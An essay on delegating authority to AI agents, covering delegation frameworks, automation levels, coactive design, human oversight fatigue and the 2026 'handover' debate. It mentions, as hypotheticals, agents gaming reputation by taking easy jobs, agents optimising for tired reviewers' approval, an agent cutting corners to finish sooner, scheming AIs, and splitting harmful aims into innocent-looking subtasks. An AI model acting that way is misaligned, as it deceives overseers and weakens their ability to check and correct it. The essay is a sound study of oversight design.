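In February 2026, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero proposed a way to set how much authority an AI agent has when another agent passes it work. Their paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treats delegation as a series of decisions about authority and responsibility as well as about who does the work. Under this approach, a shop owner who asks an AI agent to chase unpaid invoices would also decide what authority the agent has and who is responsible for the work.

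The agent first assesses the task. Tomašev and colleagues list 11 properties, including complexity, uncertainty, cost and how much private information the work requires. Three most directly affect how freely an agent can delegate: how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can undo the result, and how easily someone can verify it. Finding overdue accounts is reversible and easy to check, so the agent can pass it on with few restrictions. Emailing customers is irreversible and calls for tighter control. How stern to be with an old customer is largely a matter of preference, so the owner should have a say. Short, predictable and unimportant tasks can skip the whole procedure, since the checks would take more effort than the work justifies.

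The agent then splits up the task. Under contract-first decomposition, it delegates a piece only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If a piece is too subjective or takes too many resources to check, the agent divides it again. "Recover the money" would be hard to verify, but a simple program can check the result of "list every invoice more than 30 days overdue" against the ledger. Some pieces go to people because the available agents are unreliable or the field requires human judgment.

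Next, the agent looks for someone to do each piece. Tomašev and colleagues favour markets in which people and AI agents bid for work. A contract then sets the role, its limits, the reporting schedule and how the work will be verified. It also states whether the winning bidder must follow a narrow specification or may set its own sub-goals. Agents with good records would get more freedom, though the researchers point out that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy jobs.

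Permissions enforce these limits. For routine work, an agent may have standing access to the tools it needs. Where mistakes are serious, it gets access only while it does the task, with human approval where appropriate. An agent that delegates work can grant only the part of its own access that the work requires. The shop's agent might be able to read and edit the accounts, but it would let a second agent only read the unpaid invoices. The second agent could narrow that permission again for a third. If an agent starts to behave suspiciously, the system should cancel its permissions all along the chain.

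The agent that delegated the work monitors its progress. It can automatically reassign a reversible task that fails, but if a task that is both irreversible and important fails, the agent must stop the work or call in a person.

The last step is verification. The delegator can inspect the result, hire an independent auditor, require a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, or pay several agents to check the result and reward those who agree with the majority. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B checks C's work and answers to A for C's mistakes. A then checks B's work and signed evidence that B checked C's. To keep responsibility from fading over a long chain, the researchers add "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human to renew its authority.

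The proposal is much more useful to a designer than a number on a scale because it ties the amount of authority to features of the task. It is still only a design, and current technical standards lack parts of it. Tomašev and colleagues note that MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, has no built-in way to limit a tool to read-only access, and that under A2A, a standard for communication between agents, a task counts as complete without further verification.

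Checking each link also gives less assurance than it might seem to. If each of five checks in a chain is sound 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five will be sound only about 77% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that someone with a harmful aim could divide it into tasks that each look innocent. Splitting work until every piece is easy to verify may therefore make the overall aim harder to see. It also matters who classifies the task, because an agent that wrongly treats an email as reversible would have no reason to ask anyone before sending it.

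### What a scale of levels leaves out

The ten levels combine several separate questions. Levels 2 to 4 mostly concern how far the computer narrows the choice, levels 5 and 6 concern what happens if the person does nothing, and levels 7 to 9 concern what the person finds out afterwards. A designer may want to decide these independently. One agent could ask for approval of every action but explain almost nothing, while another could act alone and report in full. The scale ranks the first agent as having less authority, but its user may understand less of what is going on.

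The scale also implies that a person loses control whenever a machine does more. According to Zheng and colleagues, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman instead treats automation and human control as two dimensions and argues that both can be high at once. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer chooses the picture, sees a preview and can delete the result.

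Levels of automation can explain the photographer's choice of picture, because the four-stage model already allows the camera to be highly automated for some functions and hardly at all for others. But they don't explain the delete button, because being able to preview or undo an action gives people more control without taking any work away from the machine. This works well for photographs, which people can judge at a glance and discard without consequences. It is much harder to arrange for a sent email or a long piece of research.

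A different objection is that levels don't help designers predict how people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, re-examined a 2014 review of 18 experiments. Only four had used anyone other than students, and in those four, 10 of the 12 reported correlations between the degree of automation and performance, workload or awareness of the situation were zero. A zero meant that a study had found no statistically significant difference, and small studies can easily miss a real one. But Jamieson and Skraaning also tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. More automation made no measurable difference to the operators' performance or workload, and it improved their awareness, which automation is usually feared to reduce.

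Some practitioners have tried levels of automation and given up on them. Several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels, then dropped the levels. A US working group reported that they did so because the levels assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker whose group had spent several meetings on levels asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody did.

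The usual reply is that the levels were meant as a description. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken them more seriously than expected. The scale is still useful as a description because it shows how far Nolla's app moves between the first two stages. The reply is less convincing for the four-stage model, which Parasuraman and colleagues offered as an objective basis for choosing what to automate. Sheridan, who helped write both, later doubted that such choices could become a science. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as expecting the design of large systems to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

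When Jamieson and Skraaning helped plan how crews would run highly automated nuclear plants, they faced questions that could not be answered by choosing a level of automation. They had to consider whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that represented them all, and whether a single crew member should handle that communication or the whole crew should hear it.

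## Designing how people and machines depend on each other

The nuclear planners asked how people and machines would work together once each had a share of the job. Some researchers argue that design should start with that question rather than with dividing up tasks, because a system often fails in the connections between tasks. Their evidence goes back to British coal mines after the Second World War.

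### The same machines with different results

Miners had traditionally worked short stretches of coal in small, self-organised groups. Mechanised "longwall" mining put many more men on one long face and split the work into specialised tasks. Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, argued that this broke up the groups that safety and productivity had depended on, so the new machinery produced less than expected. They concluded that designers should work out the technical and social sides of a job together.

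In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues later compared two longwall faces in the same seam, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On one face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men worked as a single team. They shared their pay equally, rotated among tasks and shifts, and went on to the next task whenever they finished early.

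| Measure | Separate groups | Single team |
|---|---|---|
| Working time lost to stoppages and extra tasks | 32% | Under 1% |
| Production cycles running late | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20% | 8.2% |
| Output, as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

Most of the time lost on the first face went to work that one group had made for another. The cutters were paid by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving some coal for the next group to dig out. The men who shovelled the coal were paid by the ton and took little care in placing the roof supports, which others later had to move. An engineer who assessed each task separately could have found nothing wrong with any of them.

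Trist and colleagues studied only one coal face of each kind, and claimed to have found the direction of the effect rather than its size. Pay and teamwork also changed together. A further comparison helps a little, because its two teams both shared their pay but rotated jobs to different degrees. The team that rotated more extracted only 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, so shared pay and responsibility probably explain more of the original gap in output than rotation does. But when the work got heavier, one-day absences doubled in the team that rotated less and hardly changed in the team that rotated more.

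### The work that automation creates

Dekker and Woods (2002) reject the Fitts list and its successors in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* because these methods treat a machine as a substitute for a person at one task. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Somebody has to instruct the machine, monitor it and fit its output into everyone else's work. Dekker and Woods think designers should be asking how to make people and machines "get along together".

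Suppose an AI system begins to schedule road maintenance. Baber, Salmon and Waterson point out in *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems* that highway engineers might need a new role confirming the schedule, while traffic managers might have to take on some of the scheduling. Both would then have more people to coordinate with. If an engineer used to take an hour to draw up a schedule, and now takes half an hour to instruct the system and check its schedule, the system saves only half an hour. Checking a schedule also takes different skills from writing one.

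Allocation is still necessary under this argument, since someone has to decide whether the system or the engineer draws up the schedule. But the argument does mean a fair comparison has to include the new work. Price and Pulliam's procedure partly allowed for this, because it included a check on whether anyone could do the job left to the human.

*A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym* (Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues, 2002) proposed an "un-Fitts list" of what people and machines need from each other. Machines need people to keep them aligned with the context and to correct their models when the world changes. People build machines to help them stay informed about events and to extend what they can perceive. Current AI models handle context far better than the machines of 2002, but they still rely on people to supply facts missing from their data.

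### Seeing, predicting and directing

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned these ideas into a design method. It distinguishes between hard dependencies, where one party can't do the work without the other, and soft ones, where help makes the work faster or more reliable. A robot that can lift only 50 pounds has a hard dependency on help with heavier loads. A colleague who says "watch your step" meets a soft one. Meeting one dependency can create another. A blind person who needs a guide dog to find the way also needs a means of telling the dog where to go.

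Coactive design has three requirements.

- **Observability:** each party can see the relevant parts of what the other is doing and what it knows.
- **Predictability:** each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does, through commands, suggestions or warnings.

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already called for observability and directability, and counted knowing what the machine will do next as part of observability. Johnson and colleagues made this predictability a separate requirement. They also warned against maximising any of the three, because too much information can be as bad as too little.

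Johnson's team tested its method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team's operator guided a simulated humanoid robot through tasks such as driving a car and attaching a hose to a tap. DARPA restricted communication to encourage teams to make their robots autonomous. Johnson's team accepted the penalty for using more bandwidth and designed for cooperation instead. It won with 52 of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39.

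The team first wrote a script that made the robot grasp and lift the hose by itself. It kept failing because the robot could not detect whether it had a proper grip and the operator could not check. The team then let the operator step through the script and see each action in advance, but any failure still meant starting again. The script became dependable only when the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. In the contest's five hose runs, 8 of 50 scripts failed, and the operator recovered from all eight.

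A contest can't isolate the effect of a design method, since the teams also differed in skill and software. In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe a controlled experiment that gives weaker support. Twenty-four students each collected coloured blocks with a software agent at four levels of autonomy. As autonomy rose, the agent took less effort to manage, but the students found it harder to know what it was doing. At the highest level, the student and the agent sometimes carried the same colour of block without realising it. Most students thought they had done best one level lower, where they still chose the agent's task and it chose which room to search. However, the differences in completion time were not statistically significant.

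The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software included a function called MCAS, which moved the tail surface to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it on two flights. It pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull up, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

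The pilots on the first flight could not have predicted what MCAS would do, because nobody had told them it existed. The warning meant to show when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on most 737 MAXs. Pilots could direct the system to some extent, because a pair of switches cut the power to the tail's motor. Boeing reminded airlines of the switches after the first crash, and the crew of the second flight used them. They then could not move the tail by hand, and restored the power.

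Before US regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors and act only once each time the angle became too steep. It also limited MCAS so that pilots could always counteract it with the control column. MCAS still performed the same function, so a table of who does what would look the same before and after. The changes mostly affected what pilots could see, predict and override. Poor training and weak regulation also contributed to the crashes.

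### A table for changing a live database

Johnson and colleagues plan for these needs with an interdependence table. They break a task into steps, then rate how well one party could perform each step and how much the other could help. The table below replaces their colour ratings with words.

Suppose an online shop has 12,000 pairs of customer records that may be duplicates. An engineer asks a coding agent to merge the true duplicates in the live database while customers are using it. The ratings are illustrative.

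| Step | Agent as performer | Engineer as supporter | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define a duplicate | Some ability, but not enough, because it doesn't know that many families share an email address | Essential | See: the agent's rule, with sample pairs. Direct: a way to edit the rule |
| Write the program | Able | Can make it more reliable | Predict: a list of everything the program will change |
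| Test it on a copy | Able to run it, but may miss wrong merges | Can make it more reliable | See: records before and after, with doubtful cases first |
| Run it on the live data | Able | Can't help during a batch, but can between batches | Predict: batches of a fixed size. Direct: a pause after each batch, and a stop button |
| Notice harm and undo it | Unreliable, because it receives error messages but not customers' complaints | Can make it more reliable | See: a log of every merge. Direct: a command that restores the old records |

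The agent needs information about people too, such as whether a colleague is editing the same records or whether the engineer has gone home and can't answer a question. A full table would also include the reversed roles, with the engineer merging the records by hand while the agent suggests likely pairs, but at 30 seconds a pair this would take 100 hours.

Designers should recheck the table whenever they change something. If the shop removed the pauses to save time, the engineer could no longer help during the live run, and the last row would have to make up for that lost help. Johnson's team made this mistake with its first hose script.

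De Winter and Dodou objected that theories of complementarity can't tell an engineer what to automate. The table partly meets this objection by showing where a person's help is essential and where it would be wasted. The designer still has to choose among workable options, and Johnson and colleagues expect that choice to remain "more of an art than a science".

The ratings can also change during the work. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) suggests judging each party by its capability, predictability and integrity. Capability includes whether the party is free at that moment. Integrity covers the tension between a party's own goals and the team's, and whether it stays within legal and ethical limits. An agent that merged doubtful pairs to finish sooner would lack integrity, even if it were capable and predictable.

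### Who works out the consequences

An interdependence table covers the people and machines that share a task, but their decisions often affect others. In *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025) therefore propose also mapping the whole system's decision points, where a person or machine has a choice of action, and its responsibility points, where they identify the consequences of their decisions.

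In the shop, choosing the rule for duplicates is a decision point. If the rule is wrong, the first person to learn how it affects customers may be someone on the complaints desk who had no part in choosing it. A map would show this gap, and the shop could then ask the complaints team to look at sample pairs before the merge. In the 737 MAX, the choice to rely on a single sensor was a decision point. When Boeing assessed the consequences, it assumed that pilots would recognise a fault and respond within seconds, although it had not told them about the software.

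Waterson and colleagues illustrate the approach with example experiments and list many open questions. Marking a responsibility point on a map doesn't ensure that anyone there has the time or knowledge to foresee what will happen.

### Keeping the overseer able to oversee

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that most AI agents fail the people who are supposed to supervise them. Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. This requires following its plans, reasoning, tool use and exchanges with other programs, all of which appear faster than anyone can read them. The paper says in summary that "oversight degrades the overseer", because constant requests for approval tire people out and relying on the agent can erode the skills they need to check it.

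Training could make this worse. If developers count each approval as a success, they may train agents to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility but do not demonstrate it in a working agent. They do cite evidence that users prefer and trust models that flatter them.

Their proposals fall into six groups, all of which the shop could use.

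1. **Strategic friction.** The engineer judges some pairs before seeing the agent's answers.
2. **Decision design.** The shop specifies which actions need approval, groups related changes into one review, and leaves checks that need no judgment to software.
3. **Behavioural monitoring.** The shop tracks whether reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and plants known errors to see whether the engineer catches them.
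4. **Training and exercises.** The engineer regularly does some of the work without AI and practises spotting fluent but wrong output.
5. **Workload and scheduling.** Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs.
6. **Role design.** The reviewer has the necessary expertise, gains nothing from approving the work, and has no output target that rewards haste.

Planted errors are especially useful because they measure oversight directly, but a precise figure requires many of them. If an engineer misses 6 of 20, the best estimate is a 30% miss rate, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 54%. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike tools that make them think harder. They base their proposals on earlier research into automation and do not test them as a whole.

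They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while keeping track of a plan already under way.

### When agents are too fast to follow

That reply raises a problem for coactive design itself. At 100 merges a second, the shop's agent would finish all 12,000 pairs in two minutes, and the engineer could check only four in that time. If people have to follow everything an agent does, they either slow it down until it is hardly worth using or pretend to keep up.

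However, people don't have to take part in every step. In the robot contest, signals took at least half a second to travel, so the operator could do little to help the robot balance. Johnson's team left balancing to the robot and worked hard to make its walking reliable. The operator concentrated on slower tasks, such as checking whether the hand had a good grip on the hose.

The shop can do the same by having the agent merge 100 pairs and then stop. Checking them would take the engineer 50 minutes. If 3% of the agent's merges are wrong, there is a 95% chance that the first batch contains at least one mistake, and the shop can fix the rule before it affects more customers. If only one merge in 1,000 is wrong, the first batch will probably contain no mistakes, and about 12 will occur over the whole job. Keeping the old records would let the shop correct them when customers complain. The agent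 can therefore work at any speed within a batch, as long as irreversible harm builds up slowly enough for people to notice.

This is harder when an agent's actions have effects elsewhere. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that agents can act across many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread through several workflows. If each merge automatically emails the customer the combined order history, restoring the records won't retrieve a message that went to the wrong person. The shop would have to hold the emails until someone had checked the batch.

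Some work can't wait for a person to check it. An agent defending a computer network against an automated attack may have only seconds to act. People can limit its powers beforehand and shut it down later, but they can't direct each move. A second program could monitor the agent at the same speed, but people would also need to see, predict and direct what that program does.

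## Whether some decisions should stay with people even if AI decides better

Most of the reasons given so far for keeping people involved would no longer apply if AI became good enough. A physician approves prescriptions because the app might pick the wrong cream, and an engineer checks merged records because the agent might merge the wrong ones. If the app and the agent make fewer mistakes than the people checking them, someone has to decide whether those people should keep their roles.

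Some people think that certain decisions should stay with humans no matter how well a machine would make them. Others think that once AI has been shown to decide better, refusing to let it decide causes deaths. The heads of the largest AI companies quarreled publicly over this in November 2026.

### Judging, caring and self-government

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. People confided in it, and some psychiatrists began to talk of automated therapy. This alarmed Weizenbaum, who argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers should not do certain tasks even if they can. He accepted that a computer might reach correct decisions in a court or a clinic, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

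Weizenbaum's argument depends on a distinction between deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, and choosing, which takes judgment formed by living a human life. A judge who sentences someone to five years in prison has some idea what it means to miss five years of a child's growing up. A program might also arrive at five years, and that might be the right sentence, but it has no experience from which to understand what losing those years means. Weizenbaum thinks a defendant or a patient is owed a decision by someone who has that understanding.

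This argument is more convincing for caring than for judging. Someone who is grieving wants another person's attention, which a machine can't supply however good its letters are. A defendant mainly wants a fair verdict. If a program convicted half as many innocent people as judges do, it would be hard to justify the additional wrongful convictions by appealing to a judge's understanding. Weizenbaum's case also rested partly on the limits of computers at the time. He wrote that because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom.

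Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face make a different case in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control the user gives up, from a model whose output doesn't affect what the program does, to an agent that writes and runs its own code without human limits. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level and that developers should not build agents at the highest one. As one example, they cite a 1980 false alarm in which US warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. People checked other warning systems, found no sign of an attack, and called off the alert.

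Their argument for giving people a role is based on safety, because machines fail in ways that only an outside check will catch. In principle, the argument would no longer hold if a machine never failed in those ways. Anyone who still wanted to reserve decisions for people would need to show that deciding is valuable in itself.

Self-government is the usual candidate for something that should stay with people even if AI would decide better. A financial adviser who would invest your savings better than you do may offer to manage them but may not take them without your permission. The same seems to hold for a whole society. People who lose a vote can often accept the result because they had a say in it, and a wise ruler who imposed a slightly better policy would take away that say.

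But self-government also includes the freedom to delegate. Voters already let central banks set interest rates, and a country that voted to let an AI run its economy would be exercising self-government in that vote. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's freedom does not extend to selling themselves into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that was supposed to justify it. On this reasoning, people may hand over any decision they can later take back. A permanent transfer is harder to defend, especially since it would bind people born after the vote.

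### What people want to keep

Surveys can show whether people want to keep some decisions, though not whether they should. In early 2025 Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,500 US workers for *Future of Work with AI Agents*. The workers rated tasks from their own occupations, covering 844 tasks across 104 occupations. For each task, they said how much they would want an AI agent to do it if the agent could do all of it, and they rated how much human involvement they wanted on a five-level human agency scale. Using the same scale, 52 AI experts rated how much human involvement each task technically required.

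| Level | Part played by the person |
|---|---|
| H1 | None, because the agent does the task alone |
| H2 | A little input, which improves the result |
| H3 | An equal partnership that does better than either alone |
| H4 | Input without which the agent would fail |
| H5 | Continuous involvement throughout the task |

Workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks. Equal partnership was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations, and on 47.5% of tasks workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary. The scale defines its levels by what the task needs, so a worker who chose H4 may have been predicting that the agent would fail. The 47.5% figure therefore isn't clear evidence that workers want some roles reserved for people.

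In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) extended the question beyond paid work. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person rated one of five scenarios, chosen at random, in each of nine areas of life, for a total of 2,601 ratings of 45 scenarios. The main question was how much of a task they would want an AI system to do, from none to all of it, if the system could do the whole task. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel, and less willing to delegate mental health, physical health and professional work.

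People who trusted the agent more wanted more automation, so some of the reluctance to automate would probably fade if agents proved reliable. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less of it, and a better agent would not ease that worry. Concern about privacy was not associated with how much automation people wanted once the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

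Everyone who wanted at least some AI involvement also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. In 66.2% of the usable answers, people asked for help or collaboration, and in 48.0% they asked the AI to carry out the task itself (an answer could count as both). Only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or make the final decision. Wheeler and colleagues interpret the answers as a preference for "bounded autonomy", which the 8.8% figure only partly supports, although people answering an open question don't list everything they take for granted. For example, the students who wanted OpenClaw to check with them before it emailed a professor might never have mentioned this without being shown the email task.

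Neither team asked about the hardest case, where the AI would do the task better than the respondent. They also asked people mostly about their own work and lives, so the answers are little evidence about who should make public decisions such as setting taxes.

### The cost of refusing

The case for letting AI decide is strongest where everyone agrees on what a good result is and the results have been counted. Driving is the standard example. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported in September 2026 that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, adds that the cars drove 271 million miles and that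 the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists. These figures work out to about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance, or 0.7 per million miles compared with 3.8.

Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but an independent study by the IIHS, a research body funded by US insurers, also found that its robotaxis did better than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes of any kind per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as an exception. In Los Angeles, the number of Waymo crashes tripled as the fleet grew, but Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that the rate per mile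 fell and that most of the incidents were minor.

Only a serious flaw in the comparison could explain away differences this large, but they concern injuries more than deaths. A little over one person dies on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars had covered. The human average also includes people who drive drunk or exhausted, so a careful driver gains less by switching.

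The argument for handing decisions to AI is still strong. Nearly 40,000 people die on US roads in a typical year. If driverless cars could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean nearly 20,000 more deaths, and people who wanted to keep driving for pleasure would be asking others to bear that risk. Supporters want to apply the same reasoning to medicine, disaster prevention and eventually many other areas.

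Another argument for handing decisions to AI is that people will eventually have to. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that people who refuse to defer to capable AIs on more and more decisions will become uncompetitive, and that beyond some level of capability people won't be able to control AIs anyway. It concludes that it would be safer for people to choose when to defer, and to defer only to AIs that aren't scheming against them and are only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research, implementation and strategy. Someone can accept this and still think human control would have been better. The argument is weakest where it takes competition as given, because governments and companies could agree to slow it down.

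### The dispute of November 2026

People in AI safety circles had discussed handover, the deliberate transfer of governing authority from people to AI systems, for years. In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander distinguished it from a more extreme view. According to Parekh's summary in *AI: 'Handoverism'* (2026), successionists want AI to replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests, while handoverists put human interests first but think aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds the handoverist view plausible.

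The writer Ruxandra Teslo brought the idea to a wider audience on 11 November. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes someone building AI at a large lab who said they did not prefer handover but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that some version of this view is held by 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs, and by a higher share of people in core roles inside them. The estimate is rough at best, because it comes from conversations over a few weeks.

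Two weeks later, Mills (2026) reported on opinion inside Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions said a consensus had formed among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. A company spokesperson said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued publicly for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

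Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks, which vary a good deal in how much authority they would give to AI.

| When | What Amodei said | Kind of authority |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 essay | In one possible future economy, AIs might distribute resources by what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on the basis of human values | Over society |
| November 2024 | AI systems will lead research and give orders to humans and other AIs | Over people at work |
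| February 2026 | In life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over", once society has had time to adapt | Over particular decisions |
| February 2026 | Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if adversaries deploy them first | Over killing |

He had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI. The article mentioned an old Anthropic slide, disclosed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

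Amodei responded to the Axios report the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will to AI. He wrote that AI must stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared handing control to AI with autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes AI governing, but thinks more autonomy is often desirable, and would save many lives, when AI completes a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He would still slow or stop some automation, for example where it threatens severe job losses or lets AI build more powerful AI with too little supervision.

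Readers disagreed about whether to believe him. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record, and notes that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, has also disavowed the idea. The table contains some evidence for each view. The remark about resources describes AI governing, but as one possibility among several, and people often describe futures they don't want to bring about.

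The rival executives had spoken before the Axios story appeared, and neither named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* conference. Amodei replied that rivals, whom he did not name, were repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

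OpenAI followed on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement signed by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. It presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes its two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on the gap in capability, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits. That is harsh, since the second principle would bind a developer if somebody else set the threshold and judged the safeguards, but limits that evolve with the technology could easily fail to restrict it.

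Amodei, Wang and Altman all reject handing society over to AI. Mowshowitz says they lack a plan for keeping people in charge of systems far more capable than humans, and the only stable alternative to handover that he can identify is not building superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use aligned AIs to monitor other AIs and keep misaligned ones too weak to be dangerous. The proposal would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one.

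### Dean Ball and the "silent consensus"

Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks the AI industry has given up on human control too early. He presents this as his own view, not necessarily OpenAI's, in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which is adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard. The consensus is that AI will surpass people and gradually take over running companies and governments. In the lecture, as reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

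As evidence that displacement isn't inevitable, Ball argues that people who believe it is have already been wrong about its pace. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he says, they would have predicted far more unemployment and loss of human power than there has been. This is a fair point about forecasts, but it only shows that displacement is slower than they expected. Ball himself conceded that much of liberalism's foundation may have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones.

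He wants people to use AI to extend their own abilities, and complains that the industry lacks any positive vision of its future institutions. His more specific proposals appeared in August, when Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, listed principles for his team's work:

- Human political, social and economic institutions should keep primacy in directing world affairs, even if they change a great deal.
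- People should keep their autonomy in using AI, even at some cost to security and economic growth, and should answer for misusing it.
- A few serious risks require collective action, which should be as narrow and modest as possible.
- Law should favour individuals and small organisations over central power where it can.
- When an AI takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders' bodies or property, others must be able to trace it to a responsible human or a human-controlled organisation. People should still be able to use AI anonymously in many settings.

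Ball admits that the principles conflict. For instance, tracing actions to people is hard to combine with anonymity, and he leaves the balance to later work. Traceability also helps identify whom to hold responsible after something has happened, but it would not by itself give anyone the power to prevent it. The second principle is the most distinctive because Ball would accept a somewhat poorer and less secure society to keep self-government. He doesn't say how much poorer, and someone who thinks AI could cure cancer would challenge him on that.

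### From doing tasks to setting goals

Both Ball and Amodei need a boundary between work AI may take over and authority it may not. Being better at a task doesn't obviously make an AI better at choosing the goal. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients. An AI predicts, correctly, that a 30-year-old would gain 15 years of life from the transplant and that a 60-year-old who has waited much longer would gain nine. The kidney should go to the younger patient if the hospital aims to add as many years of life as possible, but to the older one if it aims to respect the waiting list. More accurate predictions wouldn't settle which aim the hospital should have.

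The political philosopher David Estlund argues that expertise alone doesn't give someone a right to rule, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Waymo's figures justify letting the car drive, and perhaps restricting human drivers on busy roads, but the passenger still chooses the destination.

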